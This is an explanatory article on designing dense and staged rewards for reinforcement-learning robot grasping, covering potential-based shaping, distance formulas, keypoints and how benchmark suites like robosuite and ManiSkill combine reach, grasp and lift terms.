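# Staged and distance-based dense rewards for robotic grasping and dexterous manipulation

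## Why grasping is hard to learn from success alone

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Roboticists use the method to teach arms and hands to grasp, lift and turn objects, mostly in simulation, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. In grasping, rewarding only a finished task often gives the robot nothing to learn from, so designers tend to reward partial progress too, such as bringing the gripper closer to the object, touching it or raising it a little. These extra rewards can make a hopeless task learnable, but they can also train the robot to do something other than the task.

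### Lifting a cube

The Lift task in robosuite, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, is close to the simplest possible grasping task. A robot arm must raise a cube from a random spot on a table to above a certain height. The simulator's *state* at any moment includes the arm's joint positions and velocities and the positions of the gripper's fingers and the cube. An *action* is the command sent to the arm and gripper at each step, with 20 steps per second by default. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, from a reset of the scene to a time limit, which is 1,000 steps (50 seconds) by default.

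The *success condition* is a yes-or-no test of whether the robot did the task, in this case whether the cube is high enough. Researchers use it to evaluate a policy. Training works on a different quantity, the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps ahead (15 seconds in Lift) counts for about 5% of its original value. The success condition affects training only through the reward the designer writes. An episode in robosuite does not end at success, so an arm that lifts the cube early keeps collecting reward for as long as it holds the cube up.

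A *sparse reward* depends only on whether the success condition holds. In Lift, it is 2.25 points for each step the cube is in the air and zero otherwise, before rescaling to a maximum of 1. A *dense reward* changes on most steps and gives credit for partial progress. Lift's dense reward gives up to 1 point for closeness to the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. Adding such terms to guide learning towards the success condition is called *shaping*.

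### What an untrained policy finds

An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. To lift the cube, the gripper has to reach it with an open finger on either side, close the fingers, and keep them closed while the arm happens to move up. Under a sparse reward, every episode in which this doesn't happen returns zero. The algorithm improves a policy by making actions with better outcomes more likely, so equal outcomes provide no basis for favoring one action over another.

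A robot arm touches an object in only a tiny part of the space it can move through. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) point out that a gripper one centimetre above an object and a gripper pressing on it are in nearly the same state but have quite different dynamics, and that only pressing gives any information about grasping. A robot that acts at random spends most of its training moving through free space.

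In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated robot had to grasp an object and put it on one of four shelves, with a reward only for completing the whole task. PPO, a common learning algorithm, trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward. On simpler object-lifting tasks, *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) reports that plain PPO's reward stayed almost at zero.

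A robot can learn a simple grasp from success alone. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) gave a simulated arm with three fingers a reward of 1 for raising a Lego Duplo brick 3 cm above the table and 0 otherwise. In the best setting, the first successful grasping policies appeared after about 300,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes of 7.5 seconds. Random motion sometimes lifted the brick, and this happened often enough for the arm to learn. When the task was to grasp the brick and then stack it on another, the arm did not learn from the sparse reward. Each additional step that has to go right lowers the chance of accidental success, and for stacking that chance was too small to learn from.

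In a further experiment, the same group kept the sparse reward for stacking but started each episode at some point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Every run then learned a robust policy within a million steps. So the sparse reward was good enough to define the task, but an untrained policy starting from the table never got close to earning it. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without a ready-made controller. It starts episodes with the gripper near the object, already holding it, or close to the goal, so that success is common from the outset and its value can spread backwards to earlier states. Its reward still includes two general distance terms, one for the gripper and one for the object.

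Placing a robot mid-grasp is easy in a simulator but awkward on a workbench. Success-only rewards are still widespread on real robots too, according to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), which notes that they are sample-inefficient because the robot gets no feedback until it has finished the task.

### Fresh and stored experience

How much a rare success contributes to learning depends on the algorithm. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is *on-policy*. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, uses it for a few rounds of updates, and then discards it. If one episode in ten thousand contains a lift, that lift directly affects only the updates made from its batch.

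An *off-policy algorithm* can learn from experience that older policies produced. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) are the usual examples in manipulation. Both store every step as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and train a second network, the Q-function, to estimate the return that follows a given action in a given state. The Q-function can learn from any record, whichever policy generated it, so one lucky lift can be reused in hundreds of updates. Popov and colleagues found that when DDPG made one update per robot step, only a few runs had learned to grasp after a million steps. The 300,000-step result came from making 40 updates per step. Iten and colleagues trained SAC entirely on a fixed dataset collected earlier by a policy that sought out surprising touch signals and received no task reward.

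An off-policy algorithm can also learn from stored failures by replaying them as though the outcome they reached had been the goal, which is called goal relabelling. Without this or a similar technique, it has no advantage over PPO when it has stored no successes.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

If success is too rare to find, the designer can add smaller rewards along the way, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. In a classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a learner on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a bicycle on a short line of positions that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move in the right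 direction also gains 3 points, moving forward gains 2 overall and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle returns to where it started with 1 more point. Without discounting, it can repeat this forever and collect more than any return available at the goal.

The repair is to charge for the move back what the move forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell put this in general form in 1999, in the paper from which Klassen's slides take their title, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a score, called the potential. Then add to the task reward, for every step from a state s to the next state s′, the amount

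F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the cube, Φ could be the negative of the distance in metres from gripper to cube. Without discounting, moving the gripper from 30 cm to 20 cm away adds 0.1 to the reward, and moving it back to 30 cm subtracts 0.1.

The proof that this does no harm is short. Over three steps, with each payment discounted as usual, the shaping adds up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

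Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, so the intermediate potentials cancel. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The second term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. If the first term vanishes, every policy's return shifts by the same constant, so their ranking does not change.

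The first term fades out in an endless task if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, but it may remain when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this does harm. A learner can finish in either a good state, with reward 100 and potential 10, or a bad state, with reward 0 and potential 1,000. From a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ respectively, so the bad state gives more for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, even if it stops at a time limit. How much this matters in practice depends on the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, the leftover factor γᴺ is negligible after the 1,000 steps of Lift (about 0.00004), but it is 0.22 after the 150 steps that Popov and colleagues used.

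The theorem also requires the γ in F to be the same as the γ in the return. If γ is exactly 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state. The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, but a later extension allows it to change if each step subtracts the old state's potential as evaluated on departure and adds the new state's potential as evaluated on arrival. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the theorem's converse, that no other form is safe for all possible dynamics. People tend to overstate this result, since a shaping term of another form may still be harmless in a particular task.

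Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO to cross small grid mazes with a limited view. In a maze with a line of lava, the success rate averaged over training was 0.56 with no shaping and 0.45 with a potential based on straight-line distance, a difference well within the noise. A potential based on the shortest walkable path raised it to 0.84. In an easier maze with a narrower view, every run without shaping learned, but 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never did. Although these experiments used grid worlds, the lesson applies to grasping too, because the theorem covers only which policy is best and not how an algorithm learns it.

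### Paying for where the robot is

Unlike rewards of this form, most manipulation rewards are given at every step for being in a good state, rather than for reaching a better one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, makes the same distinction between direct shaping, which uses the value of Φ itself as a reward, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ. The dense rewards in robosuite are direct, as are those of Popov and colleagues and Yin and colleagues.

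In Lift, an arm that moves to the cube and hovers there for the whole episode can collect close to 1,000 points for closeness alone, before rescaling. If the designer used the same closeness score as a potential, the arm would receive at most 1 point for the approach and, ignoring the discount, nothing for staying. The usual grasping reward adds the closeness score at every step, so the policy-invariance theorem does not cover it. Finishing the task can still be the best policy in Lift, because the arm receives more per step for holding the cube up than for hovering. But this depends on the sizes of the terms and the length of the episode, so the designer has to check it case by case.

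### Gaming and failing to learn

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward without doing what the designer intended. The error is in the task specification, and the learning algorithm may be working correctly.

Gaming can look like a failure to learn, since the cube stays on the table in both cases. The success rate is low in both, but the return is high in gaming and low in a failure to learn, as with PPO and the four shelves. A few of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's unshaped runs in the lava maze never learned to reach the goal and received almost no reward. They also deliberately repeated the bicycle's mistake by rewarding each move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal without penalizing moves away from it. None of those 20 runs learned the task, although the unshaped agents mastered the easier of the two mazes. The agents circled until time ran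 out and collected a bonus of about 11 per episode, compared with roughly 2 for walking directly to the goal.

More exploration, better starting states or a denser reward can help a policy that has not yet found any reward. If a policy is gaming its reward, it needs a different reward, and a stronger algorithm may make the problem worse. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues note in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a very good algorithm can find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong specification, where a weaker one would have missed it and stayed closer to the intended behaviour.

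## Distance terms: paying the gripper to approach the object

A distance term computes a reward from the distance d between a point on the gripper and a point on the object. The formula determines how much the reward changes as the gripper moves, and the choice of points where the gripper ends up. Distances in the formulas below are in metres.

### From distance to reward

The simplest distance reward is r = −d, where d is the distance from the gripper to the object in metres. An arm 30 cm away loses 0.3 points per step, and an arm 1 cm away loses 0.01. Moving 1 cm closer raises the reward by the same amount at any distance, so the learning signal never fades. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses this term on a physical arm, locating the object with a depth camera and colour segmentation, and adds separate rewards for a firm grasp and for a 7 cm lift.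 One drawback is that the reward is never positive, so if an episode ends when the object falls off the table, the arm can stop its losses by knocking it off.

Squaring the distance makes large errors count for more, but it leaves almost no reward for the final approach, since going from 1 cm to contact gains only 0.0001. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) compared distance formulas on a simulated human arm that had to press buttons. Among the agents that learned the task well, those trained on squared distance were considerably slower than the rest.

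Simulated grasping tasks often use the reward term 1 − tanh(kd), where d is the gripper's distance from the target. Since tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as d grows, the term is close to 0 far away and reaches 1 at the target. A gripper resting there receives 1 from this term at every step. The constant k sets how quickly the reward falls off with distance. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, a tutorial for robot learning in simulation, writes the term as 1 − tanh(d/std), so k is 1/std.

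The exponential exp(−kd) has the same range and the same slope at the target as 1 − tanh(kd), but it decays more slowly with distance. Far from the object, 1 − tanh(kd) is approximately 2·exp(−2kd), so it decays twice as fast as the exponential. With k = 10, a gripper 30 cm away gets a reward of 0.050 from the exponential and 0.005 from the tanh version. *COWBOY* (2026), a system for training robots to handle objects with their whole body, uses exp(−5d), which gives 0.22 at the same distance.

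The reciprocal 1/(d + ε) falls off more slowly still and is very steep near contact. The constant ε caps it at 1/ε. *Efficient Representations of Object Geometry for Reinforcement Learning of Interactive Grasping Policies* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2022) sets ε to 0.025, which limits the term to 40 per step. Moving from 30 cm to 29 cm adds about 0.1, and the last centimetre adds 11. Other rewards have to be large to matter beside such a term, and the paper's reward also includes a success bonus of 5,000.

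A tolerance band gives a reward of exactly 1 anywhere inside a chosen range and less outside it. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, part of a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, the designer sets the band, a margin and the value at the margin, which is 0.1 by default. Outside the band, the default curve is 0.1 raised to the power (x/m)², where x is the distance beyond the band and m is the margin. The reward is 0.56 at half the margin and 0.0001 at twice the margin. A margin of zero makes the reward sparse. The term doesn't reward moving closer once the gripper is inside the band, which is useful when any position within a centimetre or two will do. The curve is worth checking, though, because the "hyperbolic" option in this code drops from 1 straight to 0.5 at the edge of the band.

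All of these formulas reward the gripper's position. The alternative is to reward the change in distance since the last step, d_{t−1} − d_t, which is undiscounted potential-based shaping with −d as the potential. With d in metres, each centimetre of approach earns 0.01 at any distance, and a gripper at rest earns nothing, even if it is touching the object.

### Where the signal fades

A policy improves by finding which movements raise its reward, so the slope of the formula matters more than its value. This table gives the slope and value for two values of k. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* uses k = 10 for its approach term, and the cube-picking task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* uses k = 5.

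| Distance | 1 − tanh(10d) | Gain from moving 1 cm closer | 1 − tanh(5d) | Gain from moving 1 cm closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| 10 cm | 0.238 | 0.045 | 0.538 | 0.040 |
| 5 cm | 0.538 | 0.082 | 0.755 | 0.048 |
| 1 cm | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.950 | 0.050 |

With k = 10, moving one centimetre closer from 30 cm away earns about a hundredth of the reward that the same movement earns near contact. Halving k makes the reward for that centimetre nearly nine times larger at 30 cm and half as large near contact. At any distance d, the slope is greatest when k is about 0.77/d, which is 2.6 at 30 cm and 15 at 5 cm, so no single value of k suits the whole approach.

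Other reward terms, such as effort penalties, can easily outweigh a distance term with a weak slope. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* tested an exponential distance term on a simulated arm. The term's slope 30 cm from the target is 5% of its slope at the target. In the button task, plain distance gave success rates of at least 96% when combined with a success bonus and any of four effort penalties. Under two of those penalties, the exponential term did worse than both plain and squared distance. In a pointing task, some agents trained with the exponential term and an effort penalty held the arm outstretched and could not get the finger into the target.

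One remedy is to add a wide term to a narrow one. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) does this for the distance between two parts that a robot hand must fit together. For the cube, adding 1 − tanh(2d) to 1 − tanh(10d) would raise the gain per centimetre at 30 cm from 0.001 to about 0.015.

### Choosing the two points

On a two-finger gripper, the usual *reference point* is the midpoint between the fingertips, often called the tool centre point. When this point coincides with the centre of a small object, the object lies between the fingers. A point on the palm or wrist cannot reach the object's centre. If the palm is the reference point, the arm can raise its reward by pushing the palm against the object, even when the fingers are not positioned to close around it.

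Using the midpoint also has a drawback, because it stays in the same place whether the fingers are open or closed. If a gripper comes down with its fingers shut on a cube with 4 cm sides, the fingertips stop on the top face, 2 cm from the cube's centre, where the reward 1 − tanh(10d) is 0.80 per step. To get a higher reward, the gripper has to rise, open and come down again around the cube, but at 5 cm from the centre the reward falls to 0.54. Pressing on top is therefore a local optimum, because every small movement away from it lowers the reward.

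*GraspARL* (2022), which trains a robot to grasp moving objects, reports that a distance reward alone easily leads the robot to collide with the object. It adds a positive reward for bringing the gripper's centre inside the object's bounding box, the smallest box that encloses it. Rewards other than distance can also teach a gripper to press on top of the object. In *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping* (2019), the gripper learned to do this under a reward for successful grasps, because a flaw in the simulator let the fingers snap into place around the object.

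A distance term also doesn't depend on direction, so an approach from the side gets the same reward as one from above. *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024) trained an arm to bring a held peg to a cube and added a half-weight reward term for alignment along one axis, so that the arm would approach from above.

The object's centre is easy to compute but may be a poor place to grasp. The fingers can't reach the centre of a wide box, and the centre of a mug is empty space. Mosbach and Behnke found that rewarding closeness to the centre of mass sped up learning compared with no distance term, but biased the hand towards grasps that fail on large or irregular objects. They got better results by measuring from the fingertips to the object's surface. A designer who knows where the object should be held can use that point instead, and *COWBOY* allows either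 the object's centre or a grasp point.

When a hand has several fingers, the designer also has to decide how to combine their distances. Using the average draws all the fingers in, which suits a grasp. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a hand holds a block with some fingers and presses a button with another. The reward uses the smallest distance among the free fingers, so the closest one presses the button. The designer also has to choose which point on the object to use when measuring its height, as Popov and colleagues found when their arm flipped a Lego brick instead of lifting it.

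### Comparing several points at once

The distance between a single pair of points doesn't constrain orientation, so a gripper can have its midpoint exactly on target and still be turned the wrong way. The designer could add a separate term for the angle, but then has to decide how many degrees of error should count as much as a centimetre. *Keypoint distances* avoid the need for an angle term by fixing several points to each body and measuring the distance between each matching pair. If three or more points that are not in a line all coincide with their partners, both position and orientation are right.

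*Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger* (Allshire, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) compared two rewards for a three-fingered robot that had to move a 6.5 cm cube to a target position and orientation. One reward added a position term to an angle term. The other summed a closeness score over the cube's eight corners. On the real robot, policies trained with the corner reward succeeded in 82.5% or 77.5% of 40 trials, depending on how they observed the cube's pose, and policies trained with separate terms succeeded in 60% or 55%. The corner reward did better even though the researchers had spent many hours tuning the separate terms and very little time tuning the corner reward.

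The spacing of the keypoints now determines how many degrees of rotation count as much as a centimetre of displacement. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) trains a hand to use tools and takes the largest of four keypoint distances as the error. The keypoints lie on the corners of a box 14 cm long and 3 cm wide and high, because many tools are elongated. Tilting the tool's long axis by 30° moves the keypoints 3.7 cm, but rolling the tool by 30° about that axis moves them only 1.1 cm. With the position exactly right, the success tolerance of 1 cm allows about 8° of tilt and 27° of roll. The spacing can also be wrong for the task. With keypoints on a parallel gripper, a half-turn produces a large error, even though the gripper holds a box equally well either way round.

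### Hovering over the cube

SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, shows what a distance term teaches when little else supports it. A Panda arm has to lift a cube with 4 cm sides by 2 cm. The reward at each step is

r = 1 − tanh(10d) + h/0.02,

where d is the distance from the arm's end-effector link to the cube's centre and h is the height in metres by which the cube has risen. Success adds 100 points and ends the episode. The policy controls seven arm joints and the torques on two fingers.

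The distance term rewards the arm for going to the cube and staying there, which is called *hovering*. Neither it nor the height term rewards closing the fingers. Whether the hand grips the cube or surrounds it with open fingers, d and h are the same, so the reward is too. Gripping raises the reward only if the arm then lifts the cube, and moving up without the cube lowers it. If the hand starts 10 cm from the cube's centre by this measure and rises 2 cm empty, its reward falls from 0.24 to 0.17 per step. If it takes the cube along, the height term adds a full point. The policy still has to discover the combination of gripping and lifting by accident.

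The 10 cm figure is realistic because the tutorial measures from link 8. In the standard Panda model, this is the flange that carries the hand, about 10 cm behind the fingertips. An arm in a perfect position to grasp therefore gets only about a quarter of the reaching reward, and it can get more by moving its wrist closer to the cube. Lifting is still the better policy, because with a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever at 0.24 per step earns a discounted total of 24, compared with 100 for success.

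A user on NVIDIA's developer forum described the same symptom in *RL Lift env can't train successfully*. The standard Franka arm learned the lifting task, but the user's own robot "could only go close but not pick up", although its gripper could clamp when tested separately. The post doesn't establish the cause. The experiments with the simulated human arm show the effect more clearly because they deliberately removed the other reward terms. With only a distance reward, agents found the correct button but touched it from the side without pressing it properly. In the pointing task, the finger had to stay inside a sphere for half a second, but agents often hovered near the boundary. Success was below 25% in both tasks, and adding a completion bonus raised it to at least 90%.

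Another solution is to train the policy only to position the gripper for the grasp. Genesis' *Manipulation with two-stage training*, a simulator tutorial, uses exp(−D) as its only reward, where D is the summed distance between keypoints on the gripper and on a box. The gripper stays open while the policy runs, then a script closes it and lifts. Keypoints matter here because the script works only if the policy leaves the gripper at the right angle.

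### Paying for progress instead

*Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) notes that a reward can credit only decreases in the remaining distance, instead of scoring that distance at every step.

Xu (2025), in *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity*, credits the reduction in a task where a two-finger gripper has to find an object buried in plastic beads by touch. The gripper moves in a horizontal plane in steps of up to 1 cm along each axis, and the episode ends when it attempts a grasp or has taken 100 steps. The reward is

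r = 20 · (1/(d_t + 0.1) − 1/(d_{t−1} + 0.1)),

plus 800 for retrieving the object, where d is the horizontal distance between the centres of the gripper and the object. Moving from 30 cm to 29 cm earns 1.3 points and the last centimetre earns 18. The full approach from 30 cm earns 150 points, however long it takes. If the same score were paid for closeness, a gripper centred on the object would get 200 points per step. It could then collect more in five steps of waiting than by retrieving the object, and attempting a grasp would end the income.

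This is nearly the potential-based form of Ng, Harada and Russell, with 20/(d + 0.1) as the potential, except that Xu leaves out the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, leaving it out adds 1% of the potential to the reward at each step. That is at most 2 points, too little to outweigh 800. Xu's experiments did not vary the reward, so the robot's success rates (54% on training objects and 63% on new ones) are not evidence that rewarding progress works better than rewarding closeness.

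A progress reward can repeat the mistake behind Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle if it penalizes retreating less than it rewards advancing. An early example, *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control* (2015), gave +1 for any move closer and −1 for any move away. Because this ignores the size of the move, a robot could in principle gain net reward by taking several short steps in and one long step out. A configuration example in DexForce's *Reward Functors* weights a cube's progress towards its goal by 2.0 and loss of progress by 0.5, so sliding the cube back and forth gains net reward on every cycle.

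Penalising retreat in full discourages a hand from letting go, which it sometimes has to do to get a better grip. Allshire and colleagues rewarded each fingertip for moving towards the cube and penalised it equally for moving away. This sped up early learning, but they had to switch the term off after 50 million steps so that the robot could learn to release the cube and grasp it again.

Kedia and colleagues avoid both problems by rewarding the hand only when it gets closer to the object than it has been before. Their approach reward is 50 · max(d* − d, 0), where d is the average distance from the fingertips to the object and d* is the smallest value of d so far in the episode. Backing away carries no penalty and repeating part of the approach adds no reward, so the total for an approach from 30 cm cannot exceed 15 points. *SimDuoReal* (2026) uses the same rule for moving an object towards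 its goal with two hands. The drawback is that the reward depends on the past as well as the present state, so the same hand position can lead to different future rewards depending on how close the hand has already been. During training, Kedia and colleagues therefore give d* to the network that estimates future reward.

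## Joining reach, grasp and lift into one reward

A distance term rewards moving the gripper toward the object, but picking the object up also requires grasping and lifting it. Designers therefore divide the task into *stages*, such as reach, grasp, lift and place, and write a reward for each. A *stage indicator* is a yes-or-no function for whether the robot has completed a stage, such as grasping the object.

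The designer must combine the stage rewards into one number per step. They can add the rewards, take the largest, multiply them, or give a later reward only while an earlier stage's condition holds. These rules can give much the same reward on a clean grasp and lift, but they differ more when the arm drops the object or the task requires it to let go.

### Adding the terms

The Lift task in robosuite uses a plain sum:

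r = reach + grasp + lift

The reach term grows gradually to 1, while the grasp and lift terms are all or nothing, at 0.25 and 1. Dividing by the maximum, 2.25, puts the total on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1 − tanh(10d) as the reach term, where d is the distance from gripper to cube in metres, one attempt goes like this:

| Moment in the episode | Reach | Grasp | Lift | Sum | Sum ÷ 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
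| Gripper 30 cm from the cube | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 10 cm away | 0.238 | 0 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| 5 cm away | 0.538 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 | 0.239 |
| One finger touches the cube, centres 1 cm apart | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| Both fingers close, gripper centred on the cube | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.556 |
| Cube off the table but below the required height | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.556 |
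| Cube above the required height | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Cube back on the table after a drop, gripper 5 cm away | 0.538 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 | 0.239 |

Touching the cube with one finger earns nothing extra, because the grasp term requires contact from both fingers. Raising the cube also earns nothing until it passes the required height, so the arm must find the last part of the lift by trial and error. TwoArmLift, a robosuite task in which two arms raise a pot by its handles, has a smoother lift term. It adds 0.1 points for each centimetre the pot rises above 5 cm, and at 10 cm the full success reward of 3 replaces the sum.

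In a summed reward, each term is computed separately, so an arm that drops the cube can keep part of its reward. The arm in the table loses the grasp and lift rewards but still gets 0.538 for being near the cube, which guides it back for another try. But an arm that knocks the cube upwards without gripping it still gets the lift reward while the cube is high enough.

Adding the stage rewards together works best when each stage can stay completed during the later ones. This is possible in Lift because the gripper stays centred on the cube throughout the lift. If a task ends with the arm putting the cube down and backing away, the arm loses its grasp reward and then its reach reward, so the reward for finishing has to be large enough to make up for both.

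### Taking the largest

Stack, in which the arm must place one cube on another, avoids that cost by taking a maximum:

r = max(reach + grasp, lift + align, stack)

In robosuite's cube-stacking task, reaching earns up to 0.25 and grasping adds 0.25. Lifting the cube earns 1, and aligning it over the other cube adds up to 0.5. A finished stack earns 2. robosuite takes the largest of these three stage totals and divides it by 2. Releasing a stacked cube therefore loses the grasp reward but doesn't change the final reward, because the stacking total is already the largest.

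With the cube in the air and well aligned, the arm gets close to 1.5 points per step, but if it drops the cube on the way, it gets at most 0.5. Because the reward is the maximum of its entries, changes in the smaller entries don't affect it. For example, while lift and align together give 1.2, a weakening grip doesn't change the reward until the cube falls. In Lift's sum, losing contact with one finger would immediately lower the reward by 0.25.

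PickPlace has four objects and a bin for each. It also takes a maximum, but over single terms:

| Term | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 to 0.1, by distance to the closest object | none |
| Grasp | 0.35 | the gripper holds an object |
| Lift | 0.35 to 0.5, by height | the gripper holds the object |
| Hover | 0.5 to 0.7, by distance to the bin | the arm has lifted the object |
| Object in its bin | 1 for each object | none |

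The reward at each step is the total divided by 4, or by 1 in the versions with a single object. With two objects in their bins and a third held right above its own bin, the reward is (1 + 1 + 0.7)/4 = 0.675. If the arm drops the third object outside the bin, the 0.7 falls to 0.1 or less, but the two placed objects still add 1 each to the total at every step.

Even after normalising, the same return can reflect different amounts of progress on different tasks. Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *robosuite*, trained SAC on nine tasks with 500-step episodes and a maximum reward of 1 per step, for a maximum return of 500. SAC solved three tasks, including block lifting, and made slow progress on the other six, including stacking and pick-and-place. With the constants above, an arm that held one cube over the other for a whole Stack episode would collect about 0.75 × 500 = 375 points without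 stacking them. In the four-object PickPlace, holding one object over its bin for the whole episode would collect only about 88.

### Paying a later term behind a gate

A *gate* is a condition that must hold before a later term counts. The lift and hover terms in PickPlace have gates, and ManiSkill's cube-picking task uses them inside a sum. The arm has to carry a cube to a goal point, often in mid-air, and its reward is

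r = [1 − tanh(5d)] + g + g·[1 − tanh(5e)] + p·[1 − tanh(5v)],

where d is the distance from gripper to cube, e the distance from cube to goal, and v the overall speed of the arm's joints. The indicator g is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. The indicator p is 1 while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal. Success, meaning a cube at the goal and a nearly motionless arm, sets the reward to 5, and the code then divides by 5.

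Suppose the arm holds the cube 10 cm from the goal, with the gripper centred on it. The reward is 1 (reach) + 1 (grasp) + 0.54 (goal) = 2.54. If the arm drops the cube and the gripper ends up 5 cm away from it, the grasp and goal terms both fall to zero, leaving only 0.76 for reach. Without the gate, the goal term would still reward a cube on the table, and the arm could increase that term by pushing the cube to the spot beneath the goal.

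The lift reward can also depend on the hand's distance from the object instead of on a grasp. MotrixLab's lifting task gives its lift term a weight of 30, against 1.5 for the approach term, but the lift term applies only while the cube is above 4 cm and the hand is within 5 cm of it. The distance condition excludes a cube flying away from the hand, which the ungated height term in SAPIEN's tutorial would reward. However, the hand can be close to the cube without gripping it, and the large weight gives the robot a strong incentive to exploit any position that meets both conditions without a real grasp.

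Gates also remove information from the reward. ManiSkill's reward does not depend on the goal's position until the gripper has hold of the cube. This does little harm if the reach term brings the arm to a position where an accidental grasp is likely. But if grasping is itself the hard part, the gated terms have practically no effect early in training.

### Multiplying soft conditions

A gate multiplies a reward term by 0 or 1. A softer version multiplies it by a score between 0 and 1, so a half-met condition earns part of the reward. Meta-World, another benchmark suite, builds many of its rewards this way.

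*rgb stacking* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) is the code for a task in which a gripper stacks a red object on a blue one. Its lift reward multiplies a grasp score by a height score. The grasp score is 1 for a detected grasp and up to 0.5 for closing the fingers without one. The height score rises from 0 to 1 as the object goes from 5.5 to 10 cm above the basket floor. Halfway through this range, the reward is 0.5 with a detected grasp and at most 0.25 with closed fingers alone. A further factor sets the reward to zero if the object leaves the work area.

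A reward that multiplies its factors is zero whenever any factor is zero. An arm that drops the object back into the basket loses the whole lift reward, however tightly its fingers are closed. Products also give little signal early on, when scores are low. If two scores are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and doubling one of them adds only 0.01, whereas it would add 0.1 to a sum.

Lee and colleagues combine a reach score a and a grasp score b using a gate and a product. The reward is a/2 while a is at most 0.9, and a·(0.5 + b/2) above that. The reach score passes 0.9 about 2.3 cm from the object. An arm can therefore earn nearly half the reward by approaching with open fingers, and the grasp score supplies the other half once the gripper is close enough for closing to be useful.

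A hard factor in the wrong place can remove more reward than the designer intended. TwoArmLift multiplies its success reward by zero if the pot tilts by more than 30 degrees. In robosuite's sample code, the partial rewards apply only before the pot reaches the success height. Two arms that raise a pot tilted this far past 10 cm therefore lose their reach and contact rewards and get nothing, which is less than they got while the pot was still on the table.

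### Where each range should begin

robosuite's designers want dense rewards to be "(mostly) non-negative and non-decreasing" along attempts that solve the task. For stages, this means that the least the robot can earn in one stage should be no lower than the most it could earn in the stage before.

In PickPlace, the lift term begins at 0.35, the value of a grasp, and the hover term begins at 0.5, where the lift term ends. If a designer raised the reach term's maximum from 0.1 to 0.5 to strengthen the approach signal and changed nothing else, an arm next to the object would already receive 0.5. Under the maximum rule, neither gripping the object (0.35) nor lifting it (at most 0.5) would then increase the reward. The arm would have to grasp and lift the object before the reward could rise again.

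The effect is worse if a later stage's reward replaces the earlier one, even when the earlier one is larger. The reward would then fall from 0.5 to 0.35 as the fingers closed, so training would tend to discourage the grasp.

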